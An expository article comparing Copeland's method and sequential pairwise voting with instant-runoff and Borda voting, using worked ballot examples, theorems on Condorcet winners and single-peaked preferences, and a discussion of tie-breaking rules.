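# Copeland's Method and Sequential Pairwise Voting Compared with Instant-Runoff and Borda Voting

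## Four ways to count the same ranked ballots

Copeland's method and sequential pairwise voting both elect one winner from three or more candidates by using majority votes between two candidates at a time. Copeland's method compares every possible pair and elects the candidate who wins the most comparisons. Sequential pairwise voting puts the candidates in a fixed order, matches the first against the second, then the winner against the third, and continues until one candidate is left. Copeland's method is named after Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in 1951, some 650 years after the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull did.

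Two better-known rules use the same ranked ballots. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Maine, Alaska and many US cities use it, as does Australia for its House of Representatives. The Borda count gives candidates points for their positions on the ballots and elects the one with the highest total.

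Comparing rules like these is part of social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The field goes back to a dispute in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda, who wanted to add up all the support each candidate received, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who held that a candidate who would beat every rival one-on-one ought to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the dispute as unsettled, with theorists today on both sides.

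### From ballots to pairwise contests

A small invented election shows all four rules at work. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, a primer by a legal scholar and an economist, imagine three candidates on a political spectrum, with Blue at one end, Red at the other and Purple between them. With 100 voters, the ballots are:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
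| 45 | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25 | Purple | Red | Blue |
| 30 | Blue | Purple | Red |

A pairwise contest compares two candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other. Neither candidate has to be anyone's favourite. The 45 Red voters, for example, count for Purple in the contest between Purple and Blue, because that is how they would vote if Red were not running. Going through the pairs gives a second table, in which the margin is the winner's votes minus the loser's:

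| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Purple against Red | 55 to 45 | 10 |
| Purple against Blue | 70 to 30 | 40 |
| Red against Blue | 70 to 30 | 40 |

With *m* candidates there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so three candidates need three comparisons and five need ten. One set of ranked ballots is enough for all the comparisons.

Purple wins both of her pairwise contests, so she is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate one-on-one. An election can have at most one Condorcet winner, because two would each have to beat the other.

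An election can also have no candidate who beats each of the others head to head. Foley and Maskin give a case in which 35 voters rank x, y, z, 34 rank y, z, x, and 31 rank z, x, y. Then x beats y by 66 to 34, y beats z by 69 to 31, and z beats x by 65 to 35. Voting theorists call this a majority cycle. It can happen even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because the three majorities consist of different groups of voters.

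### The four counts

**Copeland's method.** A candidate gets one point for each pairwise win and half a point for each pairwise tie. The candidate with the highest total, called the Copeland score, wins. Purple scores 2, Red scores 1 for beating Blue, and Blue scores 0, so Purple wins. Purple's narrow win over Red earns her as much as her easy win over Blue. Some writers score wins minus losses instead, which ranks the candidates in the same order because this equals twice the Copeland score minus (*m* − 1).

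The textbook section *Copeland’s Method (Pairwise Comparisons)* uses half points in an example with 20 voters and five candidates. Candidate D beats B, C and E and ties with A at 10 votes each, for 3½ points. A and C come next with 2½ each. D wins the election but is not a Condorcet winner, because it only tied with A.

**Sequential pairwise voting.** The order in which the candidates meet is the agenda. With three candidates, all that matters is who sits out the first vote, so there are three agendas to check:

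- Red meets Blue first. Red wins 70 to 30, then loses to Purple 55 to 45.
- Purple meets Blue first. Purple wins 70 to 30, then beats Red 55 to 45.
- Purple meets Red first. Purple wins 55 to 45, then beats Blue 70 to 30.

Purple wins every time. Sequential pairwise voting by show of hands takes only *m* − 1 votes for *m* candidates. With five candidates, that is four votes, while Copeland's method needs ten. An agenda can also be a bracket with two semifinals and a final.

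Sequential pairwise voting here means only what writers on parliaments call the amendment procedure. It is easy to confuse with the successive procedure, which many European parliaments use. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) defines both. Under the successive procedure, the chamber votes on one option at a time and adopts it if a majority prefers it to every option still to come. Suppose three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b, and the options come up in the order a, b, c. Only one voter prefers a to both of the others, so a is rejected, and then b beats c by 2 to 1. The amendment procedure elects a, because a beats b and c by 2 to 1 each.

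**Instant-runoff voting.** A candidate with more than half of the first-place votes wins immediately. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest drops out, each of those ballots goes to its next choice still in the race, and the count repeats. Red has 45 first-place votes, Blue 30 and Purple 25. Purple drops out, all 25 of those ballots go to Red, and Red beats Blue 70 to 30. Red wins even though 55 of the 100 voters ranked Purple above Red.

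**The Borda count.** With three candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1:

- Purple: 3 × 25 + 2 × 75 = 225
- Red: 3 × 45 + 2 × 25 + 1 × 30 = 215
- Blue: 3 × 30 + 1 × 70 = 160

Purple wins again, this time narrowly. Many writers use 2, 1 and 0 points instead, which takes 100 off every total here and changes nothing else. On that scale, a candidate's Borda total equals the number of votes she collects across all her pairwise contests, because each ballot gives her one point for every rival ranked below her. Purple has 55 + 70 = 125, Red has 45 + 70 = 115, and Blue has 30 + 30 = 60.

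Copeland's method counts the wins in the pairwise table, and the Borda count adds up the votes in the same table. IRV cannot work from the table because it does not record who is ranked first on each ballot. Suppose 55 voters had ranked Purple > Red > Blue, 15 had ranked Red > Purple > Blue, and 30 had ranked Blue > Red > Purple. Every pairwise contest would have the same vote totals as before, so the Copeland scores, agenda results and Borda totals would not change. But Purple would have 55 first places, and IRV would elect her immediately.

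### When the Borda count departs from the majority

The Borda count happened to agree with the pairwise rules on Purple. In a second election, also with 100 voters, it picks a different winner than they do. Sixty voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A.

A has a majority of first places and beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so Copeland's method, sequential pairwise voting under any agenda, and IRV all elect A. The Borda totals are 220 for A, 240 for B and 140 for C, so B wins under Borda.

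B wins the Borda count because of where voters rank C. The 60 ballots put A one place above B, so A gains one point over B on each, or 60 in all. The 40 ballots put B two places above A, with C in between, so B gains two points over A on each, or 80 in all. If C withdrew, A would beat B under the Borda count too.

Whether this is a fault depends on how one interprets the gap between two ranks. Foley and Maskin favour electing Condorcet winners, but they still list as an advantage of the Borda count that it registers how strongly voters feel. B does look like the safer compromise, since nobody ranks B last and 40 voters rank A last. But the 40 voters' extra point against A exists only because C is running, and all 100 voters prefer B to C. A point that a losing candidate can create by entering the race is a weak measure of how strongly voters feel.

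The two can also disagree when nobody has a majority of first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an election with 21 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to C's 38 when a first place is worth 3 points and a last place 0. IRV also elects B. D is eliminated first, with no first places, then C, with six, and after C's ballots transfer, B beats A by 13 to 8. B also beat D by 21 to 0, which on Condorcet's view has no bearing on the majority preference for C over B, while on Borda's view it is also evidence of support and should not be outweighed by B's one-vote loss to C.

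### Voters who rank only some candidates

Voters in real elections often leave some candidates unranked. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) call such ballots truncated, and call a ballot that ranks only one candidate a bullet vote. Each voting rule needs a convention for handling the unranked candidates.

In a pairwise contest, a ballot that ranks only one of the two candidates counts for that candidate. A ballot that ranks neither is not counted, so the total can differ between contests. Under IRV, a ballot drops out of the count once every candidate on it has been eliminated. McCune and colleagues give an example with 480 voters and three candidates in which C is eliminated first, and the 10 ballots that rank only C drop out. B then beats A by 240 to 230, with exactly half of the ballots cast but a majority of those still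 being counted. In one-on-one contests, C would have beaten A by 250 to 220 and B by 260 to 190.

The Borda count has no agreed convention for scoring unranked candidates, and the choice can decide the election. McCune and colleagues give them no points. Foley and Maskin let them share the points the voter left unused. Suppose 15 of the 45 Red voters had ranked only Red. On the scale of 2, 1 and 0, Red still has 115 points. If unranked candidates get nothing, Purple falls from 125 to 110 and Red wins. If Purple and Blue share the unused point on each of those 15 ballots, Purple has 117.5 and wins. The pairwise rules still elect Purple, who beats Red by 55 to 45 as before and now beats Blue by 55 to 30. IRV still elects Red.

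### Why the pairwise rules always elect a Condorcet winner

Copeland's method is Condorcet-consistent, meaning that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With *m* candidates, a Condorcet winner wins all *m* − 1 of its contests and so has a Copeland score of *m* − 1. Every other candidate loses to the Condorcet winner, so it can score at most *m* − 2.

The proof that sequential pairwise voting elects a Condorcet winner is just as short, and the textbook chapter *Back into the Ring* sets it as an exercise. A Condorcet winner wins every pairwise contest, so once the agenda brings her in, she wins each remaining vote and is the candidate left at the end. The argument works for any order, so it also covers brackets. It assumes sincere voting, meaning that voters follow their true preferences at every step.

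For the other two rules one counterexample each is enough, and the elections above supply them. The reasons they fail differ, however.

IRV can eliminate a Condorcet winner before she faces anyone one-on-one. *Back into the Ring* gives about the smallest possible example, in which one voter ranks A, B, C, two rank B, A, C and two rank C, A, B. A beats each rival by 3 to 2 but has only one first place, so she is eliminated first. A Condorcet winner who reaches the last two wins, because the last round is a pairwise contest. In a three-candidate race without ties, IRV therefore fails to elect the Condorcet winner exactly when she has the fewest first places.

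The Borda count can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first, as it rejects A in the 60/40 election. Such a candidate is always a Condorcet winner, because those voters are enough to win every pairwise contest. The Borda count is therefore not Condorcet-consistent. IRV always elects a candidate whom most voters rank first, because a majority of first places ends its count immediately.

### When a Condorcet winner must exist

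All of this matters because majority cycles are not the norm. Researchers who have examined real ranked ballots find a Condorcet winner in nearly all elections. The classic explanation for why that might be so is a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

Black's condition is that preferences are single-peaked. This means the candidates can be placed on a line so that, moving away from her favourite in either direction, each voter likes each candidate less than the one before. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, describes this as a preference curve that changes direction at most once, from up to down. All voters must share the same line, but their peaks can be anywhere on it. With three candidates, the condition is that no voter ranks the middle candidate last.

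By the median voter theorem, a Condorcet winner then exists and is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when the voters line up by their favourites. Foley and Maskin prove it as follows. Let x be the median voter's favourite. More than half of the voters have their favourite at x or to its left, and more than half have it at x or to its right. Take any candidate y to the right of x. Every voter whose favourite is at x or to its left prefers x to y, because y is further from that favourite in the same direction. Those voters are a majority, so x beats y. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that x beats any candidate to its left.

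In the Red-Purple-Blue election nobody ranks Purple last, so the condition holds. Counted from the Blue end, voters 1 to 30 favour Blue, 31 to 55 favour Purple and the rest favour Red. The middle voters favour Purple, who is the Condorcet winner, as the theorem implies. In the cycle of x, y and z, each candidate comes last on at least one ballot, so no ordering of them along a line makes the preferences single-peaked.

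With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles among any of the candidates. Removing the Condorcet winner leaves the preferences over the other candidates single-peaked, so those candidates also have a Condorcet winner, and so on down to the last candidate.

The theorem guarantees that a Condorcet winner exists, but a given rule may not elect her. IRV elects Red on perfectly single-peaked ballots. The 60/40 election, where nobody ranks B last, is also single-peaked.

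Its condition is also demanding, because real electorates always include some voters whose rankings fit no common line. A Condorcet winner can easily exist without perfect single-peakedness, though. More seriously, the result does not carry over to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension, such as on both economic and social questions, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. They offer a weaker result for these elections. Under certain conditions on the electorate, no challenger can defeat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win, though a bare majority might still prefer someone else.

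### Where the two pairwise rules can part ways

Copeland's method and sequential pairwise voting under any agenda both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so they can differ only when there is none. In that case, if there are no pairwise ties, every candidate loses to someone. If we start with any candidate and repeatedly move to one who beats the current candidate, we must eventually return to an earlier candidate, which gives a majority cycle.

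In the cycle of x, y and z, each candidate has a Copeland score of 1, so Copeland's method gives a three-way tie, while sequential voting elects whoever enters last. With four candidates, the two rules can elect different candidates. *Back into the Ring* describes a club of 27 members in which 12 rank Filiz, Gerald, Helen, Ivan; 7 rank Gerald, Helen, Ivan, Filiz; 5 rank Helen, Ivan, Filiz, Gerald; and 3 rank Ivan, Helen, Gerald, Filiz. Gerald and Helen tie for the highest Copeland score with two wins each. If the candidates enter in the order Gerald, Helen, Filiz, Ivan, then Gerald beats Helen, Filiz beats Gerald, and Ivan beats Filiz by 15 to 12 and becomes president, although 24 of the 27 members rank Helen above Ivan.

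## What is proved about Copeland's score

Theorems about Copeland's score matter most in elections without a Condorcet winner, where the method must still pick someone. Some rule out plainly bad winners, and others use constructed elections to show that the method's choice can be hard to defend.

### The score and the value of a tie

If candidate *x* wins *W* of her pairwise contests, ties *T* and loses *L*, her Copeland score is *W* + ½*T*. With *m* candidates, *W* + *T* + *L* = *m* − 1.

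The half point for a tie is a convention. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, replace it with a parameter α, which can be any fraction from 0 to 1, so the score becomes *W* + α*T*. Most writers take α = ½, and a few take α = 0, which makes a tie no better than a loss. Football leagues that give three points for a win and one for a draw in effect use α = ⅓. Llull gave both tied candidates a full point, so α = 1. The evidence is a passage in his *Artifitium Electionis Personarum*, which Hägele and Pukelsheim rediscovered in 2000.

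The value of α can decide an election. Suppose P beats R and S but loses to Q, Q ties with both R and S, and R beats S. P scores 2, Q scores 1 + 2α, R scores 1 + α and S scores α. P wins if α = 0, P and Q tie if α = ½, and Q wins if α = 1. Setting α = 0 looks hard to justify here, because Q beats P and loses to nobody. Exact pairwise ties almost never happen in a large electorate, so the choice of α matters mainly to committees.

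The value of α also matters when an organiser may add any number of candidates from a pool to make her favourite win. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can determine whether she can succeed when α is 0 or 1. For every α in between, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and a typical election might still be easy to rig.

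### An election with five voters

One small election illustrates most of the results below. Two voters rank A, B, C, D; two rank B, C, D, A; and one ranks D, A, B, C. Each table cell gives the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| | A | B | C | D | Wins | Votes in all contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
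| **C** | 2 | 0 | – | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| **D** | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 5 |

A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland's method ties A and B at two wins each, and a tie-breaking rule has to choose between them. IRV elects A. C has no first-place votes and is eliminated first, then D is eliminated and its one ballot passes to A, who beats B by 3 to 2. The Borda count elects B with 11 points, shown as votes in the last column. The Copeland tie would persist in a larger electorate with a thousand copies of each ballot, because the pairwise wins would stay the same.

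Several examples in this literature, like the one with P and Q, specify only who beats whom and leave out the ballots. This is legitimate because some set of ballots produces any given pattern of wins and ties, by a theorem that David McGarvey published in 1953. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives the proof. For each contest that *x* should win against *y*, there are two voters. One ranks *x* first, *y* second and the remaining candidates below in any order. The other ranks the remaining candidates in the opposite order, then *x*, then *y*. Both voters prefer *x* to *y*, and they cancel out on every other pair, so all the ballots together produce the required pattern.

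### Candidates who can never win

The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates whose every member beats every candidate outside it. A Copeland winner always belongs to it. If the Smith set has *k* members, each beats all *m* − *k* outsiders and so scores at least *m* − *k*. An outsider loses to all *k* members and can score only against the other outsiders, so it scores at most *m* − *k* − 1. Every member therefore outscores every outsider, whatever the value of α. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only member of the Smith set, so this result extends the earlier proof that Copeland's method elects the Condorcet winner.

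When there is no Condorcet winner, membership of the Smith set may mean little. Moulin (1986) gives the example of *n* candidates in a row, each beating everyone further down, except that the last beats the first. That one result puts all *n* candidates in the Smith set. In the five-voter election, all four candidates belong to it, including C, whom every voter ranks below B.

A stricter test uses covering. One candidate covers another if she beats him and everyone he beats. Nobody can cover a Copeland winner, because if *x* covers *y*, then *x* has all of *y*'s wins plus the win over *y*, so *y*'s score is lower than *x*'s. If there are pairwise ties, the proof still works provided that *x* at least ties everyone *y* ties. In the five-voter election, B covers C. In the club election of the previous section, Helen covers Ivan, because she beats both him and Filiz, the only member he beats.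 Copeland's method therefore could not have elected Ivan, who became president through an agenda.

It follows that a Copeland winner either beats each rival or beats someone who beats that rival. If a rival *r* beats her, she must have beaten someone whom *r* did not beat, since *r* does not cover her, and with no ties that person beat *r*. For example, A loses to D but beats B, who beats D, and B loses to A but beats D, who beats A. The winner's supporters can therefore always answer a complaint that *r* beat her by naming someone she beat who beat *r*.

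Sanver and Selçuk (2010) build on this in *A characterization of the Copeland solution*. They prove that the Copeland winners are exactly the candidates with the smallest total number of steps to all their rivals. A rival that a candidate beats directly is one step away, a rival it beats through one intermediate is two steps away, and so on. A Copeland winner with *W* wins therefore needs *W* + 2(*m* − 1 − *W*) steps, or 2(*m* − 1) − *W*. A and B need 4 steps each and D needs 5. C needs 6, because it can reach B only by way of D and then A.

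Finally, a candidate cannot win under Copeland's method if every voter prefers the same other candidate. Suppose every voter ranks *x* above *y*. Anyone who ranks *y* above a third candidate then ranks *x* above that candidate too, so *x* does at least as well as *y* against every other candidate. Since *x* also beats *y*, *x* has the higher score, with or without ties. IRV and the Borda count never elect *y* either. The proof assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking, but Llull let voters judge each pair separately, so one voter could prefer *c* to *d*, *d* to *e* and *e* to *c*. The Smith-set and covering proofs hold for his voters too, because they use only the table of results.

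### Conditions that only Copeland's rule meets

Copeland did not give an axiomatic characterisation of his method, meaning a list of conditions with a proof that exactly one rule meets them all. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the first in 1980, for ranking the players in a round-robin tournament without draws. He required that players' names make no difference, that an extra win help the player who gets it, and that the order of two players not depend on matches in which neither plays. Only ranking by number of wins meets all three conditions.

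Moulin describes the last condition as a weak version of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under Arrow's full condition, the order of two players could depend only on the match between them, which gives no consistent ranking when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rubinstein's weaker condition can be met, but anyone who thinks that a win over a strong rival should count for more will dispute it. In the five-voter election, it implies that the order of A and B must not depend on the contest between C and D. Brandt and colleagues describe a method that does give more weight to wins over strong rivals, Kendall–Wei, which begins by giving each candidate the sum of the scores of the candidates it beat. A then gets 2 + 1 = 3 and B gets 1 + 1 = 2. If D had beaten C, both would get 2, so A's lead over B depends entirely on the contest between C and D.

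In 1985 Henriet characterised the method differently, allowing for ties. Moulin reports that Henriet's key condition is that reversing a cycle does not change the outcome. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three results are reversed, each candidate still has one win and one loss within the cycle.

Copeland's method is unaffected by reversing a cycle of wins, because each candidate in the cycle keeps the same number of wins. At least when there are no ties, this condition nearly determines the method. If each candidate has the same number of wins in two tables of pairwise results, then among the contests whose results differ, she must win as many as she loses in the first table, or her total would change. Contests balanced in this way split into cycles, and reversing those cycles turns the first table into the second. A rule that is unaffected by reversing cycles can therefore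 depend only on each candidate's number of wins. Copeland's method is the only such rule that also treats all candidates alike and makes a chosen candidate who gains a win the only one chosen.

How convincing this is depends on whether a majority cycle gives no information about its members. That seems fair if the three margins are about equal, but if two are narrow and one is overwhelming, reversing the cycle discards a great deal of information about the voters.

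Such results are also of limited use in arguing with supporters of other rules. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, points out that Henriet's conditions apply to tables of pairwise results, while the usual conditions for the Borda count and its relatives apply to voters' rankings. The two sets of axioms therefore cannot be compared directly. One can still check each rule against a common list of properties, but as Merlin says, the verdict then depends on which properties one cares about.

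### The shortest distance to a Condorcet winner

Klamler (2005), in *The Copeland rule and Condorcet's principle*, gives what is probably the most natural justification of the score. If no candidate beats all the others, we might elect the one who comes closest to doing so. Klamler measures closeness by how much the pairwise results would have to change, counting 2 for turning a loss into a win and 1 for turning a tie into a win. A candidate with *L* losses and *T* ties is then 2*L* + *T* away from being a Condorcet winner. Because a candidate's wins, ties and losses add up to *m* − 1, this distance equals 2(*m* − 1) minus twice the Copeland score, so candidates with higher scores are closer to being Condorcet winners.

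Without ties, a Copeland winner is therefore a candidate who needs the fewest reversed contests to become a Condorcet winner. In the five-voter election, A and B each need one reversal, and C and D each need two. The result also gives a reason for choosing α = ½ over Llull's full point for a tie, since on this measure a tie is halfway between a loss and a win.

Klamler's distance concerns only who comes first. In 1961, Patrick Slater proposed reversing as few contests as possible until the whole table forms a consistent ranking, then electing the candidate at the top. Reversing D's win over A gives the ranking A, B, C, D, whereas any ranking with B on top needs at least two reversals, so Slater's rule elects A alone. Moulin finds approximating the whole table much more appealing than the Copeland ranking, but it is far harder to compute. Copeland's method needs only a count of wins, while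 finding the Slater winners is NP-hard, and Brandt and colleagues report that it remains NP-hard with as few as 13 voters.

Neither approach accounts for how many voters support each result. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, notes that several plausible definitions of closeness to a Condorcet winner lead to different winners. Klamler's theorem justifies Copeland's method only if reversing a one-vote loss is as big a change as reversing a landslide.

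### Similar candidates can change the result

Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a three-way tie under Copeland's method. Now replace B with three similar candidates, B1, B2 and B3, who each lose to A and beat C, as B did, and who form a cycle among themselves. A now has three wins, each of the B candidates has two (over C and over another B candidate), and C has one. A wins alone because its one win over B has become three, although voters have not changed their minds about A, C or what B stood for.

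The five-voter election has the same problem. Every voter ranks C immediately below B. Without C, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, so the three tie with one win each. Adding C gives A and B a second win but leaves D with one, so D drops out of the tie.

Moulin gives a starker example with eight candidates. Five of them are similar: all five beat X and Y, and all five lose to Z. X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z. If the five can be ranked in order, each beating those below, the best of them has four wins inside the group and two outside, and is elected with six wins to Z's five. If instead the majorities within the group form cycles, so that each member beats exactly two others, each has only four wins and Z is elected. The two elections differ only in how voters rank the five among themselves, which ought to decide which of the five is best, but not whether one of them wins.

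Brandt and colleagues call a voting rule composition-consistent if it chooses the best candidates from the best groups. Copeland's method fails even a weaker version of this condition. Knockout votes satisfy the weaker version, because a group whose members all have the same result against any given outsider moves through a knockout tree like a single candidate. Moulin uses this to prove that, with eight or more candidates, no fixed tree of pairwise votes can always elect a Copeland winner, even if candidates may appear in it several times.

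Wins over weak candidates can mislead in another way. Moulin constructs an election with thirteen candidates in which *a* beats nine weak candidates and loses to three strong ones, *b*, *c* and *d*. The strong candidates have eight wins each, so *a* is the only Copeland winner. But each weak candidate is covered by *b*, *c* or *d*. Among the four uncovered candidates, *a* loses to the other three, so it is outside their Smith set. Moulin proves that with fewer than thirteen candidates, at least one Copeland winner is always in the Smith set of the uncovered candidates.

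This last case is unlikely to matter in public elections, which seldom have so many serious candidates. Similar candidates can cause trouble in a race of only four, but not when there is a Condorcet winner. She beats every rival, however many similar ones there are. If several similar candidates replace her, each of them beats everyone outside the group, so by the Smith-set theorem the winner comes from the group.

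### Margins do not count

Copeland's score ignores margins, so a lopsided loss lowers a candidate's score no more than a loss by a single vote. An extreme case is easy to build with McGarvey's pairs of voters. Suppose there are 100 voters and five candidates, with 41 pairs of voters for W over V and one pair for each of the other nine contests. W then beats V by 91 to 9, and every other contest ends 51 to 49. In those contests, V beats X, Y and Z; W beats X but loses to Y and Z; and X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

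| Candidate | Wins | Votes in all contests |
|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 162 |
| W | 2 | 240 |
| X | 1 | 198 |
| Y | 2 | 200 |
| Z | 2 | 200 |

Copeland's method elects V outright, while the Borda count ranks W first and V last. By Klamler's measure, V is closest to being a Condorcet winner because only one of its pairwise results would have to be reversed, compared with two for W. But W is closer than V if we count individual voters' changes of mind. W would need four, two about Y and two about Z, while V would need 42 voters to change their minds about W.

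The usual reply is that ignoring margins limits the influence of any single contest. In the 60/40 election of the previous section, B's 100 to 0 victory over C made B the Borda winner, but it earns B only one point under Copeland's method. Voters who insincerely rank a rival last also achieve nothing unless they change the result of a contest.

This is a good answer for lopsided contests, but in close ones the same feature gives very few voters a lot of influence. If two of the voters who rank V above X ranked X above V instead, X would win that contest 51 to 49, and all five candidates would have two wins.

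## Breaking Copeland's ties

Copeland's method needs a second rule to settle ties because two candidates can win the same number of head-to-head contests as easily in a large electorate as in a small one. A tie under IRV or the Borda count requires two vote totals to be exactly equal, which almost never happens in a large electorate.

### Why more voters do not help

With three or four candidates, no Condorcet winner and no tied pairwise contests, Copeland's method always produces a tie for first place. Three candidates must form a majority cycle, with one win each. Four candidates share six wins, and none has three, because a candidate with three wins would be the Condorcet winner. If only one candidate had two wins, the other three could have at most one each, for a total of five. At least two candidates must therefore tie for first with two wins.

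With three or four candidates and no pairwise ties, Copeland's method picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner, and the tie-break decides every other election. With five candidates, the method can sometimes pick a single winner even when there is no Condorcet winner, as it did when it elected V in the previous section.

Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, assumes that each voter is equally likely to choose any ranking. Under that assumption, every possible pattern of pairwise wins keeps a positive probability however many people vote. As the electorate grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches 91% with three candidates and 82% with four, so the chance of a Copeland tie approaches about 9% and 18%. Cycles are much rarer in real elections because voters' preferences are structured and far from random, and high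 turnout does not make them rarer.

### Two ways to break one cycle

The two main tie-breaks give different results for the cycle from the first section, in which 35 voters rank x, y, z, 34 rank y, z, x and 31 rank z, x, y.

| Candidate | Win | Loss | Win minus loss | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | over y by 32 | to z by 30 | +2 | 201 |
| y | over z by 38 | to x by 32 | +6 | 203 |
| z | over x by 30 | to y by 38 | −8 | 196 |

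If the tie goes to the candidate with the smallest loss, x wins. If it goes to the candidate with the highest Borda total, y wins, because her large win over z outweighs her slightly larger loss.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2004), in *The Fairest Vote of All*, suggested that perhaps the simplest way to complete majority rule is the Borda tie-break, which elects the candidate with the highest Borda total among those who beat the most opponents. Figure skating has used a tie-break of this kind. Foley, in *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries*, adapts the goal difference that football leagues use to separate teams. He adds up the votes for each candidate in all their contests and subtracts the votes against. With complete ballots, the votes for and against a candidate add up to the same total for every candidate, so this difference ranks the candidates exactly as the Borda count does.

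The Borda tie-break elects y, the last choice of the 31 voters who rank z, x, y. If none of them had voted, their second choice, x, would have won with 35 first places out of 69. Two of their votes are enough to change the winner from x to y. With one, x still wins, because x beats y and ties with z. With two, z beats x by 36 to 35, which creates the cycle, and y wins the tie-break with by far the highest Borda total. Voting theorists use the term no-show paradox for cases like this, where voters get a worse result by voting than by staying home. The smallest-loss tie-break elects x however many of the 31 vote.

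The difference also arises in other elections. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) compare the broader families of rules that the two tie-breaks belong to. In a three-candidate cycle, electing the candidate with the smallest loss is the same as minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. Assuming that doubling every ballot leaves the result unchanged, they prove that a Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid the no-show paradox in three-candidate elections only if it always chooses from among the minimax winners. Condorcet's proposal for three-candidate cycles gives the same winner, as do at least six later rules. The case for the smallest loss is therefore strong with three candidates, but more open with four, because a candidate may have several losses and the rules can elect different candidates.

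### Which contests should count

One of Foley's examples shows a second weakness of the Borda tie-break. Without the Conservative, who beats everyone, three of the other four candidates form a cycle: the Liberal beats the Populist by 2 points, the Populist beats the Opportunist by 4, and the Opportunist beats the Liberal by 12. All three also beat the Progressive, the Liberal by 50 and the other two by 20 each. These three tie with two wins each, and the Borda tie-break elects the Liberal, whose margins total +40, against +28 for the Opportunist and +22 for the Populist.

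If the Progressive withdraws, the three still tie, but the totals become −10, +8 and +2, and the Opportunist wins. The winner therefore depends on whether the Progressive runs, even though the Progressive loses every contest. The smallest-loss tie-break avoids this problem because it elects the Populist, who lost by only 2, whether or not the Progressive runs. The Populist is not obviously a better winner, however.

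To avoid this, a tie-break could count only the contests among the tied candidates. In the previous section's five-voter election, A and B tie with two wins each. A Borda tie-break over all candidates elects B by 11 to 8, but the same tie-break restricted to A and B elects A by 3 to 2.

The narrower count is also vulnerable to spoilers. Without C, as the previous section showed, D joins A and B in a three-way tie. A, B and D then have Borda totals of 5, 6 and 4, so B wins. When C enters, A wins instead, even though every voter ranks C below B. The winner can also change when voters reorder only the two losers, C and D. If two voters who rank C just above D swapped them, D would beat C by 3 to 2 and join A and B at two wins. The tie-break would then include all three, and B would win, although no voter had moved A or B.

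### Most wins, then smallest loss

Holliday proposes a rule for general elections with four finalists, the format Alaska uses. The rule elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins or, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest loss by margin. With four candidates the second step is unambiguous, because no candidate tied for the most wins has more than one loss.

With four candidates, the rule can elect someone who loses to another of the tied candidates. Suppose an election has the same pattern of wins as the five-voter one, but A beats B by 10 votes and D beats A by 1,000. A and B tie with two wins each, and the rule elects B because B's only loss is smaller than A's. A tie-break among the tied candidates alone would elect A. Holliday prefers B because B is much closer to beating everyone. He reports that this kind of election is extremely rare.

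Holliday justifies the rule with five axioms. They apply to rules that use only the pairwise margins, which already excludes IRV and every tie-break based on first-place votes.

| Axiom | What it requires | Rules that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity to Condorcet | If A would become a Condorcet winner by gaining some number of votes in one margin, and B would not even by gaining that number in every margin, B is not the sole winner | Copeland with either Borda tie-break (counted over all candidates or only the tied ones); Copeland with a smallest-loss tie-break among the tied candidates only |
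| Independence of Irrelevant Defeats | A changed margin between two other candidates cannot move the win from A to B | Copeland with a Borda or smallest-loss tie-break among the tied candidates only |
| Win Monotonicity | If A wins, A still wins after one of A's victories and one of B's victories over someone else grow by the same amount | Copeland with a Borda tie-break among the tied candidates only |
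| Win Dominance | B cannot win if A beats B and also beats everyone B beats by at least as much as B does | Minimax |
| Rare Ties | If no two margins are equal, there is exactly one winner | Plain Copeland; in rare cases, Copeland with either Borda tie-break |

In the cycle of x, y and z, a gain of 31 in x's margin against z would turn her loss by 30 into a win and make her a Condorcet winner. With the same gain in all of y's margins, y would still lose to x by 1. Under the first axiom, y therefore cannot be the sole winner, which rules out the Borda result. The second axiom is Rubinstein's condition from the previous section, restated for winners instead of rankings.

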